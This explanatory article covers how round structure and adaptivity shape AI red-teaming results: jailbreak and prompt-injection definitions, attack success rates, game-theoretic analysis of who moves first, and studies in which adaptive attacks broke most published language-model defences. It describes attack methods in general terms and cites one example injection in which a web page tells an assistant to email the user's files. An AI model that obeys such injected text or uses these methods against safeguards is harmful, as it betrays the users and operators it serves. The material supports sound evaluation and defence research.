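# Single-round and repeated adaptive rounds in AI attacker-defender exercises

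## What is a round, and who learns between rounds?

An attacker-defender exercise is a security test in which an attacker tries to make an AI system behave in ways its operators forbid. The defender is that system, together with any filters and instructions around it. Developers, government institutes and academic groups run these exercises, usually under the name of red teaming, to find weaknesses before someone malicious does. The attacker is often a person but can also be a second AI system, which makes it easy to repeat the contest hundreds of times and to let one or both sides change in between. The result is usually a percentage, which depends a good deal on how many rounds the organisers decide in advance to run and which side they allow to learn between rounds.

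### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the attack success rate

Many of these exercises concern two kinds of attack on large language models, the programs behind chatbots. NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's own user that aims to get round restrictions on the model's output. For example, a user might ask for forbidden instructions and present the request as research for a novel. Prompt injection exploits the way a model reads trusted instructions and untrusted text in a single stream. For example, a web page might contain an instruction for any AI assistant reading it to email the user's files to a stranger. NIST classes this case as indirect prompt injection because the attacker plants the text in outside material instead of typing it in. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 technical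 blog from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls it agent hijacking, where an agent is a model that can use tools and act for a user.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections by who is attacking whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's designer, while in a prompt injection, a third party works against the user. NIST's definitions separate the two less neatly because one is based on the attacker's aim and the other on the mechanism, so a user who types an injection into a chat window may be doing both.

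The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of battles, in which the attacker reaches its stated goal. A battle is a limited series of attempts at one goal, and the attacker wins it if any attempt succeeds. The two ways of counting can give very different figures for the same events. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for the model Claude Opus 5 reports a test in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The attacker succeeded in 0.56% of its attempts, and at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added a layer of detectors to another model, Claude Mythos 5, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. The counts are so small that this is probably noise, but a reader who saw only one rate would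 not know that the other had moved the opposite way.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the term "attack success rate" misleading. They say researchers report the share of goals met, not the share of attacks that work, so a tester can raise the figure simply by relaxing the rule for when a goal counts as met. They also show how much the figure depends on the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attempt succeeded. In their example, two systems each fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's outputs. The judge's decisions still produce success rates of 46% and 60%, because the mix of errors differs between the two systems.

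### Four things called a round

The word "round" has at least four uses, and they differ in what each side carries over.

The smallest unit is a turn, which is one message and one reply within a conversation. Both sides can see the earlier turns, so the attacker can work up to its goal gradually, and the defender can use the same history when it responds.

An attempt round is one try by the attacker, after which the attacker may learn while the defender's model and rules stay fixed. The next try usually opens a new session, in which the defender has no record of the last one. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) built a benchmark of 21 scenarios on this pattern in *Adaptive Adversaries*. In one scenario, the defender plays the meta-reviewer of a scientific conference, and the attacker controls a single author's rebuttal and tries to get a below-threshold paper accepted. The attacker has up to 15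 attempts and sees its earlier inputs, the defender's replies and the scorer's feedback, but the defender sees nothing from earlier attempts.

Whether a new try is a turn or an attempt affects how often the attacker wins. Jain and colleagues held the attacker's instructions constant and found that it won 31 of 54 battles against a defender that started afresh each time, but 17 of 54 against one that kept the dialogue in memory. Against the defender with memory, the attacker did even worse with instructions written for that kind of defender, winning 8 of 54. The experiment covered three scenarios and one attacking model, so the size of the effect may differ in other scenarios or with other attacking models.

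In an update round, someone retrains, patches or re-instructs a side before play resumes. The change can be small. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph to the defender's instructions, telling it to trust the main text of a document over later additions that contradict it, and the attacker's wins across six scenarios fell from 110 to 70 of 270 battles. Its wins fell from 23 of 90 to none in two scenarios that depended on forged authority, but stayed at 18 of 45 in one where the defender had a secret to protect. Each battle allowed up to 15 attempts, so a single update round contained many attempt rounds, and "we tested it over several rounds" could refer to either kind.

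A generation, finally, is one step of co-training, a procedure that trains attacker and defender against each other so that both keep changing.

Some counts leave out rounds. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a well-known automated attack, searches for a string of characters to append to a request. By Nasr and colleagues' account, it takes 500 steps with 512 queries to the target model at each, or 256,000 queries in total. In one comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined, the researchers ran the 500 steps, sampled a single response at the end and scored it as one shot, with a success rate of 31%. The rival method scored 89%, but it could choose from 392 responses per request.

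### Who may change

A side is adaptive if it changes its behaviour in response to what the other side does. An exercise can allow only the attacker, only the defender, both, or neither to adapt, and each of these four designs is used to answer a different question.

If neither side adapts, the exercise is a static test, in which the defender faces attacks fixed before the test began. It shows whether known attacks work on this system. Static tests take few resources, are repeatable, and give every defender the same inputs. Their weakness is that attacks are fitted to the system they were made for. Jain and colleagues took the input sequences from 62 successful battles and replayed them unchanged. The sequences worked in 125 of 186 trials against the original target, but in only 44 of 372 against other models. A model can therefore do well on a static test largely because the attacks were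 developed against a different model.

If only the attacker adapts, the exercise tests what a determined opponent can find against a fixed defence. CAISI ran both a static test and an adaptive one on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. The strongest attack already in the test suite hijacked the agent in 11% of cases. Red teamers then developed new attacks for this model on one set of tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back, where the best attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The automated attacker in Anthropic's coding test had learned from earlier models on the same 40 scenarios before it attacked Claude Opus 5, so that test falls somewhere between the static and fully adaptive designs.

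If the defender alone adapts, the exercise shows only whether an update stops attacks that are already on record. RPO, a defence that Nasr and colleagues examined, uses an optimiser to search for a protective instruction that blocks a collection of earlier attacks. It succeeded against that collection, but when the researchers let an attacker learn against RPO, the attacker reached its goal 98% of the time.

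If both the attacker and the defender adapt, the question is whether the defender, the attacker, or neither gains an advantage over time. A single success rate can't show this, because it applies only to one version of each, and either version may be out of date by the next generation.

### More tries succeed more often, even without learning

Suppose an attacker repeats the same attack and learns nothing. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same input can fail once and work the next time. Let each try succeed with probability *p*, independently of the others. One try fails with probability 1 − *p*, all of *k* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance of at least one success is therefore

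1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 14% in 15 tries, 63% in 100 and 98% in the 392 that the rival method above used. The chance rises with the number of tries, even though the attacker has not improved.

An experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues shows how far repetition alone can go. They took 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and gave them to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model, without using any jailbreak. When they sampled 50 responses per request at a high randomness setting, at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the earlier comparison had scored 88% on that model, and many of the others had scored less than 60%. The figures are not exactly comparable because the two judges were not identical and a number of the requests were hardly harmful. Still, a jailbreak method that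 does not clearly beat repeated sampling has not been shown to add much.

The formula can overstate the attacker's success when *p* is an average across goals. Suppose two systems each yield to 1% of single tries. In the first, every goal has a 1% chance on each try, so after 15 tries the attacker has reached 14% of its goals. In the second, one goal in a hundred always succeeds and the rest never do, so the attacker has still reached only 1%. For a given average, the formula gives the highest success rate that independent tries can produce, and any variation between goals lowers the actual rate. To address this, *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) proposes running each attack many times against a target with no chat history, which gives every attack its own success rate.

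The table compares published figures with this ceiling. The third column applies the formula to the one-try rate, and the last column shows what the testers observed.

| Exercise | One try | Ceiling for independent tries | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, five hijacking tasks, 25 tries | 57% | almost 100% | 80% |
| Anthropic, injection benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol, 15 tries | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |
| Anthropic, injection benchmark, Claude Opus 5, 15 tries | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
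| Jain and colleagues, all battles, 15 tries | 0.3% | 4.7% | 11.4% |

CAISI repeated the same attacks, and Anthropic's benchmark draws on attacks from a red-teaming competition. Both sets of results are below the ceiling, as expected if some goals are much harder than others. Only Jain and colleagues' battles, in which the attacker could see what had happened before, produced results above it.

Learning is the obvious explanation, but the table alone does not establish it. The one-try rate in the last row is based on 3 successes in 945 battles. That result is consistent with a true rate of 0.9%, which would put the ceiling at about 13%. A control experiment by Jain and colleagues provides better evidence. They gave attackers 15 attempts per battle on three scenarios, with or without access to earlier attempts and the defender's replies. Attackers with this history won 13 of 36 battles, while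 those without it won none of 36. Some of the advantage may come merely from not repeating failed ideas, because the experiment does not separate the effect of seeing earlier attempts from that of seeing the defender's replies. Two of the 13 wins are also doubtful because the defender had approved code that the attacker had repaired. Excluding them still leaves a wide gap of 11 wins to none, with the same number of attempts per battle.

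The number of tries an exercise should allow depends on the deployment it models. Anthropic points out that real-world attackers rarely get to practise on the system they are targeting, and that each further attempt raises the risk of detection. An exercise should allow more tries if it models an attacker who can send a million emails unnoticed than if it models one who loses their account after the third refusal.

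### The same systems, safe or broken

In the battles run by Jain and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro competed against one another, with each model in both roles. On the first attempt, Claude and GPT-5.4 never yielded in 315 battles each, and Gemini yielded in 1%. Over all 15 attempts, the same transcripts give rates of 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, respectively. The ranking also depends on the number of attempts. Claude had lost more battles than GPT-5.4 after three attempts but fewer after 15, although the final gap is well within chance. The curve was still rising when the battles stopped, so 15 attempts do not give the true rate either.

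Nasr and colleagues found a much larger reversal. They broke most of 12 published defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the 12 had reported attack success rates near zero. Two of the defences guard against prompt injection, one by marking the text the model should trust and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material. Static attacks succeeded against these two in as few as 1% of cases, while an attacker that searched each for weaknesses succeeded in over 95%. Repetition and learning both contributed to this, but the attackers also had the advantage of choosing how to attack each defence after it was complete, which counting rounds does not capture.

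## Does a one-shot test favour the side that moves first or the side that moves last?

A game small enough to solve by hand shows how much a side can gain by choosing last. Suppose a defender can install filter A or B, and an attacker can use attack a or b. The table gives the attack success rate for each pairing, as a share of attempts.

| | Attack a | Attack b |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 10% | 80% |
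| Filter B | 70% | 20% |

Filter A stops most uses of attack a but lets most uses of attack b through, and filter B does the reverse. The defender wants the share of attacks that get through to be low and the attacker wants it to be high, so any gain for one side is an equal loss for the other. Game theorists call this a zero-sum game.

### One game, three results

Suppose the defender commits first and the attacker sees which filter is in place. The attacker uses attack b against filter A and succeeds 80% of the time, or attack a against filter B and succeeds 70% of the time. A defender who foresees this installs B, which limits the attacker's success rate to 70%.

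When the attacker moves first, the defender can choose a filter to match the attack. If the attacker commits to a, the defender installs A and holds the success rate to 10%. If the attacker commits to b, the defender installs B and holds it to 20%. The attacker therefore commits to b and succeeds 20% of the time. This is 50 percentage points lower than when the defender moves first, with the same filters and attacks.

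The side that commits first is the leader, and the side that sees that choice and then responds is the follower. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who used it in the 1930s to study competing firms. The follower plays a best response, meaning the choice that does best against a known choice by the opponent.

Either side can also use a mixed strategy, which is a choice made at random with fixed probabilities, so that the opponent knows the odds but not the outcome. Let the defender use filter A with probability *q* and filter B otherwise. The two attacks then succeed at these rates:

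attack a: 10*q* + 70(1 − *q*) = 70 − 60*q*

attack b: 80*q* + 20(1 − *q*) = 20 + 60*q*

The attacker will use whichever attack has the higher success rate. Raising *q* makes attack *a* less successful and attack *b* more successful, so the defender does best where the two rates are equal. Both are 45% at *q* = 5/12.

The attacker can make the same calculation. If it uses a with probability *p*, it succeeds at a rate of 80 − 70*p* against filter A and 20 + 50*p* against filter B. These are equal at *p* = 1/2, where the rate is again 45%. The defender can therefore hold the rate to 45%, and the attacker can secure 45%, whatever the other side does. Neither side loses anything by announcing its odds in advance, so it no longer matters which moves first.

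### The max-min inequality

It is no accident of the chosen numbers that the attacker does better as follower. Write *f*(*x*, *y*) for the attack success rate when the defender chooses *x* and the attacker chooses *y*. In every game of this kind,

max over *y* of [min over *x* of *f*(*x*, *y*)] ≤ min over *x* of [max over *y* of *f*(*x*, *y*)]

On the left side of the inequality, the attacker moves first. The defender answers each attack with the filter that gives the lowest rate, so the attacker picks the attack for which that lowest rate is highest. On the right side, the defender moves first. In the example, the inequality is 20% ≤ 70%.

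For any *x* and *y*, the lowest rate the defender can reach against *y* is at most *f*(*x*, *y*), because *x* is one of the defender's options. The highest rate the attacker can reach against *x* is at least *f*(*x*, *y*), because *y* is one of the attacker's options. So the lowest rate against *y* never exceeds the highest rate against *x*. This holds for every *x* and *y*, including the *y* that maximises the lowest rate and the *x* that minimises the highest rate, which proves the inequality.

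In a zero-sum game, a side never does worse by moving last than by moving first, as long as it sees the other side's choice and finds the best response to it.

The mixed result always lies between the other two. Installing B every time is itself a mixture, with all the weight on one filter, so the defender's best mixture can't do worse than that, and 45% cannot exceed 70%. The same argument on the attacker's side shows that 45% cannot fall below 20%. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (Gao, Liu and Yu, 2022) proves this ordering for neural networks of a fixed structure that classify a finite set of examples. It also gives a two-by-two game in which all three values differ, as they do here.

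### When the order of play stops mattering

Sometimes the two sides of the inequality are equal without any randomness. Suppose the defender improves filter B so that attack a succeeds against it 15% of the time instead of 70%. A defender who moves first now installs B and concedes 20%, and an attacker who moves first uses b and also gets 20%. B and b form an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing only its own strategy. None of the four cells in the original table is an equilibrium, because in each cell one side would gain by switching.

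The gap between the two orders of play can close even when the defender does badly. If filter B instead let through 20% of attack a and 70% of attack b, both filters would be weak against b, and 70% of attacks would get through in either order.

When no pair of fixed choices is stable, randomising removes the advantage of moving last. Under the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, every zero-sum game with a finite number of options has a single value when both sides may use mixed strategies, and each side can secure this value even if it announces its probabilities first. In the example, the value is 45%.

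Real attackers may have infinitely many options, which von Neumann's theorem does not cover. A well-studied case is the adversarial example, an input such as a photograph that an attacker changes slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) introduces the problem with points on a line. Half the points belong to a negative class and sit at 0. The other half belong to a positive class and are split equally between −1 and +1. The attacker may move any point by at most 1. The defender has two classifiers. One labels everything below −1/2 as positive, and the other labels everything above +1/2 as positive.

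Each classifier alone is wrong on a quarter of the points without an attack and on all of them under attack. If the defender picks one of the two at random for each point, the error under attack falls to 75%, because the attacker has to move a negative point either left or right and each move fools only one classifier. If the attacker always moves these points to the right, the defender can cut the error to 50% by using the classifier that looks only to the left. The attacker can prevent this by tossing a coin to choose the direction for each point, which brings the error back to 75%. The figures of 100%, 75% and 50% follow the same pattern as 70%, 45% and 20%.

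Meunier and colleagues later proved that the gap vanishes in the general adversarial-example game when both sides can randomise, provided the loss is bounded and meets a mild continuity condition. An exact equilibrium may not exist, but some pair of strategies always comes arbitrarily close to one. Only the side that commits first needs to randomise. An attacker who knows the mixture of classifiers always has a best response that moves each point to a single location.

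Without randomness, the gap can be unavoidable. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker who incurs a small penalty, either for the share of inputs altered or for the size of the alterations. Such an attacker leaves alone any input that it cannot push across the classifier's boundary. They proved that the game then has no equilibrium in fixed choices, so the inequality is strict. An attack built to work on every classifier will therefore always do worse than one fitted to the classifier it faces, which agrees with the poor results Jain and colleagues had when they replayed recorded attacks on new models. Retraining a classifier to resist the current best attack will also change which attack works best against it.

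### Why a deployed model often cannot close the gap

A provider usually deploys one model behind one set of filters and keeps them fixed for a time, so an attacker who can study them plays against a leader without a mixed strategy. To have a mixed strategy, the defender would need to choose at random between defences with different weaknesses. The randomness in a language model's outputs does not count as such a choice, because each defence's success rate already averages over it. If filter B let through 70% of attack a, for example, that figure would already include the variation in the model's outputs.

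Adversarial training trains a network on the worst attacks against its current version. Gao and colleagues show that, with a suitable loss function, the ideal solution of this training is the network with the highest accuracy under attack among all networks of the same structure. A provider that must settle on one network would want this one, though in practice training may stop short of it. Even the ideal solution corresponds to 70% in the two-filter game, because it is the best that a fixed choice can achieve.

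Pinot and colleagues proved that some mixture beats every fixed classifier in their setting. They start with a fixed classifier, find the best attack on it and the best response to that attack, and use that response a small part of the time. In the two-filter game, the best attack on filter B is a, and the best response to a is filter A. Using A instead of B for just 10% of requests lowers the rate from 70% to 64%. Any share of A above zero and below 5/6 does better than B alone.

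However, the mixture helps the defender only if the attacker cannot tell which filter the defender has drawn for a request. An attacker who can tell uses b against A and a against B. At the defender's best odds, this attacker succeeds 5/12 × 80% + 7/12 × 70% of the time, or about 74%, which is worse for the defender than always using B.

Retries also weaken the mixture, because the 45% applies to a single attempt. If the defender draws a new filter each time, an attacker who sends b five times has a 93% chance of meeting filter A at least once. If the defender keeps one filter for the whole session, the attacker can work out from early failures which one it faces. A randomised defence therefore gives the most protection where attackers get few tries or learn little from each.

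Experiments with image classifiers show a gain from choosing between networks at random, but its size varies considerably. Pinot and colleagues combined an adversarially trained network with a second network trained on attacks against the first, and used the second for a random 20% of inputs. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the mixture classified 55% correctly under an attack that took these odds into account, compared with 42% for the adversarially trained network alone. Without an attack, its accuracy was slightly lower, at 80% compared with 83%. These figures are from 2020 and depend on how good the attack was. A year later, Meunier and colleagues tested other mixtures on the same images and found a gain over adversarial training of only a little more than one percentage point. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. They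 explain that such mixtures are hard to build because attacks on one network often work on another. If two networks share their weaknesses, like the two filters above that were both weak against b, no choice of odds will help.

Running several networks and combining their outputs by vote is a different method. The vote produces one predictable answer for each input, so the group behaves as a single fixed classifier. Attackers who adapted to such groups had already broken several of them when Pinot and colleagues wrote their paper.

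### When it pays to move first

The advantage of moving last depends on the game being zero-sum. In other games, a side may gain by committing first and making sure its opponent knows. For example, suppose a guard can inspect a shipment or let it pass, and a smuggler can try to get something through or stay at home. Each cell of the table gives the guard's payoff, then the smuggler's.

| | Smuggler tries | Smuggler stays home |
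|---|---|---|
| Guard inspects | −1, −4 | −1, 0 |
| Guard lets it pass | −10, +1 | 0, 0 |

The guard loses 1 by inspecting, and an inspection always catches contraband. If a delivery succeeds, the guard loses 10 but the smuggler gains only 1. If the smuggler is caught, the smuggler loses 4. The payoffs do not add up to zero, and both sides would be content with no smuggling and no inspections.

If the guard and the smuggler choose at the same time, the only equilibrium is mixed. The smuggler tries one time in ten, so the guard loses 1 on average whether it inspects a shipment or lets it pass (10 × 1/10 = 1). The guard inspects one shipment in five, so the smuggler averages 0 whether or not it tries (4/5 × 1 − 1/5 × 4 = 0).

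If the guard can commit publicly to inspecting slightly more than one shipment in five, the smuggler expects to lose by trying and stays at home. The guard then bears only the cost of the inspections, about 0.2 per shipment. It inspects about as often as before, so the saving comes from the change in the smuggler's behaviour. This outcome would not last without the commitment, because a guard who expected no smuggling would stop inspecting to save the cost, and the smuggler would know it. The guard also needs to inspect at random, because committing to inspect every shipment would keep the smuggler at home but lose the guard 1 per shipment, the same as in the equilibrium.

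This is an instance of a general result by von Stengel and Zamir (2004). In *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, they showed that a player who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the same game with simultaneous moves. That includes correlated equilibria, in which a shared random signal suggests a move to each player and neither gains by ignoring it. Their *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010) reaches the same conclusion for a wider class of games.

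The theorem agrees with the two-filter game, where a defender who moves first with the best mixture gets 45%, the same as when both sides move at once. The theorem doesn't apply to a defender who can commit only to a single filter. It also compares moving first only with moving at the same time, so it doesn't show whether moving last would be better still.

Security agencies have used the idea where guards are scarce and attackers can watch them. Lecture slides from Duke University list its use in allocating airport security, scheduling federal air marshals and distributing the resources of the US Transportation Security Administration. They cite Conitzer and Sandholm (2006) and von Stengel and Zamir for methods that find the best mixed commitment in a time that stays manageable as the game grows. In all these settings, an attacker can learn how often patrols occur without knowing where today's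 patrol is, and has a lot to lose if caught. Among AI services, the closest match would be a provider that announces what share of sessions its staff will review and bans abusers' accounts.

The defender must also know what the attacker wants. *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2019) treats machine learning under attack as a game in which the defender publishes a model and the attacker observes it before responding. The defender chooses a model by working out the attacker's best response to each possible one, which requires knowing the attacker's payoffs. If the guard in the example believed the smuggler would lose 4 by being caught, but the actual loss was only 1, inspecting one shipment in five would not deter the smuggler. The guard would have to inspect more than half.

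### Update frequency decides who leads

It can be hard to say who moved first when both sides keep changing. A spam filter may have been running for years before a particular spammer appears, and both then adjust to each other indefinitely. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the order depends on how often each side updates relative to the other.

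If a spam filter stays the same for months, the filter leads and the spammers follow, because they have time to find the emails most likely to get past it. If the operator instead retrains the filter every few hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers lead, even if the filter was there first. An email that beats only the current filter is of little use to them, because for most of the week it will face filters already trained on it. They do best to choose emails that will still get through after the operator retrains the filter.

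Zrnic and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, play approaches the equilibrium in which the slower side moves first, whichever side that is. The faster side has time to settle on its best response between the slower side's updates, so the slower side in effect chooses with that response in mind. The proof assumes, among other things, that the people facing the system learn well enough for their average result to approach that of the best fixed choice. The difference in speed must also be large. In the simulations, the faster side made 100 or 200 updates for each one by the slower side, so the result is a poor guide to a contest in which both sides update about once a month.

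In a zero-sum game, the faster side gets the follower's advantage. In other games, both sides can prefer the same order. Zrnic and colleagues describe one in which a model predicts people's outcomes by linear regression, and people can alter their data within a budget to raise their predictions. Both sides do better when the model is faster and therefore follows. If the model leads, people will use their whole budget, so the model must give the data little weight. If people lead, they hold back, because heavy manipulation would reduce that weight further. With a budget of 2 and a true effect of size 1, having the model follow instead of lead cuts its avoidable error from 0.40 to 0.25 and raises people's gain in predicted outcome from 0.4 to 0.5.

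In a typical test of an AI system, the attacker can make many attempts against each version of the defence. The attacker therefore adapts faster, and the defender counts as the first mover, no matter which side began work first. The roles would reverse if the defender could retrain after every attack.

### Testing the claim about first movers

When choices are fixed and the two sides' aims are directly opposed, a one-shot test favours the side that moves last, because the test ends before the side that committed first can respond. In the two-filter game, moving first worsens either side's result by 50 percentage points if the other side sees the choice and responds well.

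A one-shot test favours the side that moves last. Developers who publish a defence have often tested it on attacks that were already known and reported low success rates for those attacks. The attacks came first in these tests, so a developer who tuned the defence against them had the advantage of moving last. When Nasr and colleagues later fitted attacks to finished defences, the attacker had that advantage. The dates can make it seem that the first mover is favoured, because new attacks on a defence came after it had done well in its developers' tests.

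In some static tests, neither side has responded to the other, because the attacks are older than the model and its developers had never seen them. In the two-filter game, the result would be the value in any one cell of the table, from 10% to 80%. Such a test does not inherently favour either side, but a single run gives little information about what would happen if either side chose carefully.

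Moving last is also worth less to an attacker that searches badly. Suppose the defender uses filter B, and the attacker finds attack a with probability *s* and otherwise falls back on b. The attacker then succeeds 20 + 50*s* percent of the time. To beat the 45% it could secure by tossing a coin without looking at the filter, it must find attack a more than half the time. An exercise that gives the attacker too few attempts can therefore make a weak defence look sound, even though the attacker formally moves last.

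Moving first does help in the deterrence case, but a test scored by attack success rate will usually not capture this benefit, because the score makes the game zero-sum. The hired attacker loses nothing when caught, and so has no reason to hold back. If a tester told the smuggler to try every time against a guard who inspects just over one shipment in five, nearly 80% of the attempts would succeed. In deployment, the same inspection policy might face no attempts, provided that real attackers know the odds and have something to lose.

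## How much does an attacker gain when only the attacker can adapt?

In research on image classifiers, attackers have long adapted to finished defences. They usually use adversarial examples, which are pictures altered to make the classifier err. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can find these alterations by following the gradient, which shows how the classifier's error responds to a change in each pixel, over many small steps, sometimes thousands of them. A defence can make this search fail by making the gradient unreliable, even if the classifier is as easy to fool as before.

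In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found this fault in seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Some passed each picture through a step with no usable gradient. Others altered the picture at random, so a gradient calculated only once misled the attacker. The researchers replaced the faulty steps with smooth approximations and averaged the gradient over many random draws. Six of the seven defences, used on their own, then classified at most 9% of pictures correctly, and the seventh classified 55% correctly. The developers of all nine had argued that their defences would withstand an attacker who knew how they worked.

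One of the two defences without the fault used adversarial training. It classified 47% of pictures correctly under attack, and its developers' claims stood.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing, explains why existing attacks are poor evidence that a new defence works. Researchers have tuned these attacks only against existing defences, so an attack may fail on a new one because of an error that the attacker could correct. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past 13 more published defences, even though the developers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. No single strategy would have worked on all 13, and the team concluded that fitting an attack to a defence could not be automated.

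*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a tool that builds attacks from reusable parts of earlier adaptive attacks. On 10 of 24 defences, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than the leading standard set of attacks, and it did about as well or better on the rest. Software could therefore do some of the work of adapting attacks to defences, at least for images.

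### Attacks fitted to twelve language-model defences

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues argued that testing of language model defences had got worse. Developers were testing their defences against fixed sets of old prompts, or against general-purpose search methods with small budgets. The team chose 12 defences and, for each, the attacks they thought most likely to succeed.

All of these attacks repeat the same four steps. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores them by how the defended system responds, selects the most promising, and updates its method of producing the next batch. Four families of attack carry out these steps in different ways:

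- Gradient methods estimate which changes of wording would help. They are unreliable because text cannot change by tiny amounts as a pixel can.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for high scores. The model had five tries in each session and 32 sessions for each goal, and the training adjusted it across sessions.
- Search methods ask a language model to rewrite earlier candidates in the light of their scores. This version drew eight new candidates per cycle and stopped after 800 queries.
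- Human red-teaming leaves the work to people. More than 500 took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes.

One of the 12 defences, MetaSecAlign, is a model trained to ignore injected instructions. Its developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant handles simulated messages, bookings and files. The search attack reached 96% on a selection of tasks from the same benchmark.

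The next table gives results for two other models on AgentDojo, with and without defences. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust. PIGuard is a separate filter that screens incoming text. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions. Each percentage is the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded, so each scenario counts as one battle.

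| Model and defence | Fixed attack | Search attack | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, none | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| GPT-5 Mini, none | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini, PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 82 |
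| GPT-5 Mini, MELON | 0% | 71% | 110 |

The fixed attack failed against GPT-5 Mini both with and without a defence, so its results can't show whether the defence helped. Under the search attack, Spotlighting did almost nothing for Gemini but may have helped GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this, and they note that results vary a good deal between single runs of the search. PIGuard gave Gemini the most protection of the three defences, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed from 74% to 39%.

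Learning explains only part of the gap between the two columns. If each candidate uses one query, a median of 13 or 14 means that half the successes against Gemini came within the first two cycles, when the attacker had seen very little feedback. The old template was a poor attack, and a capable language model could write a better one almost immediately. Against GPT-5 Mini, the median success came between the eighth and fourteenth cycles, which gave the attacker much more opportunity to learn.

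Knowing how the defence worked also helped the attacker. Against MELON on another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without a description of the defence and in 95% with a full one. The 19-percentage-point difference is a rough measure of what an attacker gains by fitting the attack to the defence, beyond what it gains by fitting the attack to the model.

As a group, people did better than the search. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. But this compares many people with a single run of a program. Only three contestants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

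Automated attackers can also learn to raise their scores in ways unrelated to the strength of the defence. In one case, the attacking model did this by repeating a phrase many times. The researchers checked the attacks by hand to make sure that none had merely exploited the scoring.

### What an attacker learns between attempts

Jain and colleagues ran 945 battles, 315 against each defending model. The transcripts record when each win came, which allows a closer look at learning. The last column below gives an approximate success rate per attempt, calculated from the number of battles still open at each stage.

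| Attempts so far | Wins against Claude Opus 4.6 | Wins against GPT-5.4 | Wins against Gemini 2.5 Pro | All wins | Success per attempt since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 12 | 7 | 16 | 35 | 1.7% |
| 5 | 13 | 12 | 23 | 48 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 23 | 21 | 41 | 85 | 0.8% |
| 15 | 25 | 30 | 53 | 108 | 0.5% |

There were only three wins on the first attempt, too few to tell from the formula for repeated tries whether the attackers learned. The timing of the wins is better evidence. A battle stops at the first win, so if the chance of success in a given battle stayed the same from one attempt to the next, at least a third of the wins in the first three attempts should come on the first. That would be about 12 of the 35, but there were only 3. The probability of so few would be below one in a thousand, so something changed after the first attempt. This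 holds even if some goals are much easier than others.

The gain may not have come from learning, since an attacker might open with a cautious probe regardless of what the defender does. The control experiment, in which attackers won only when they could see their history, makes this explanation less likely. With access to history, Claude won 11 of 18 battles and GPT-5.4 won 2 of 18, so the value of feedback depended heavily on the model. Attackers also received generous feedback, which included the scorer's response as well as the defender's.

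The same difference between attackers appears in the main experiment. Claude won 53 of its 315 battles as attacker, Gemini won 38 and GPT-5.4 won 17. The three models differed less as defenders. Jain and colleagues point out that an attacking model may refuse to write some attacks, so a low count can reflect the attacker's safety training as well as its skill.

The attackers often found a weakness specific to one defender. In one scenario, a coding assistant had a previous user's password in its context and had to keep it secret. Claude lost 9 of 15 battles there, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini lost one each. In the conference-reviewing scenario, Gemini lost 8 of 15 and the other two lost none. The researchers reran both scenarios with 60 battles per defender. In the password scenario, Claude lost 30, GPT-5.4 lost 6 and Gemini lost 3. In the reviewing scenario, Gemini lost 26, GPT-5.4 lost one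 and Claude lost none.

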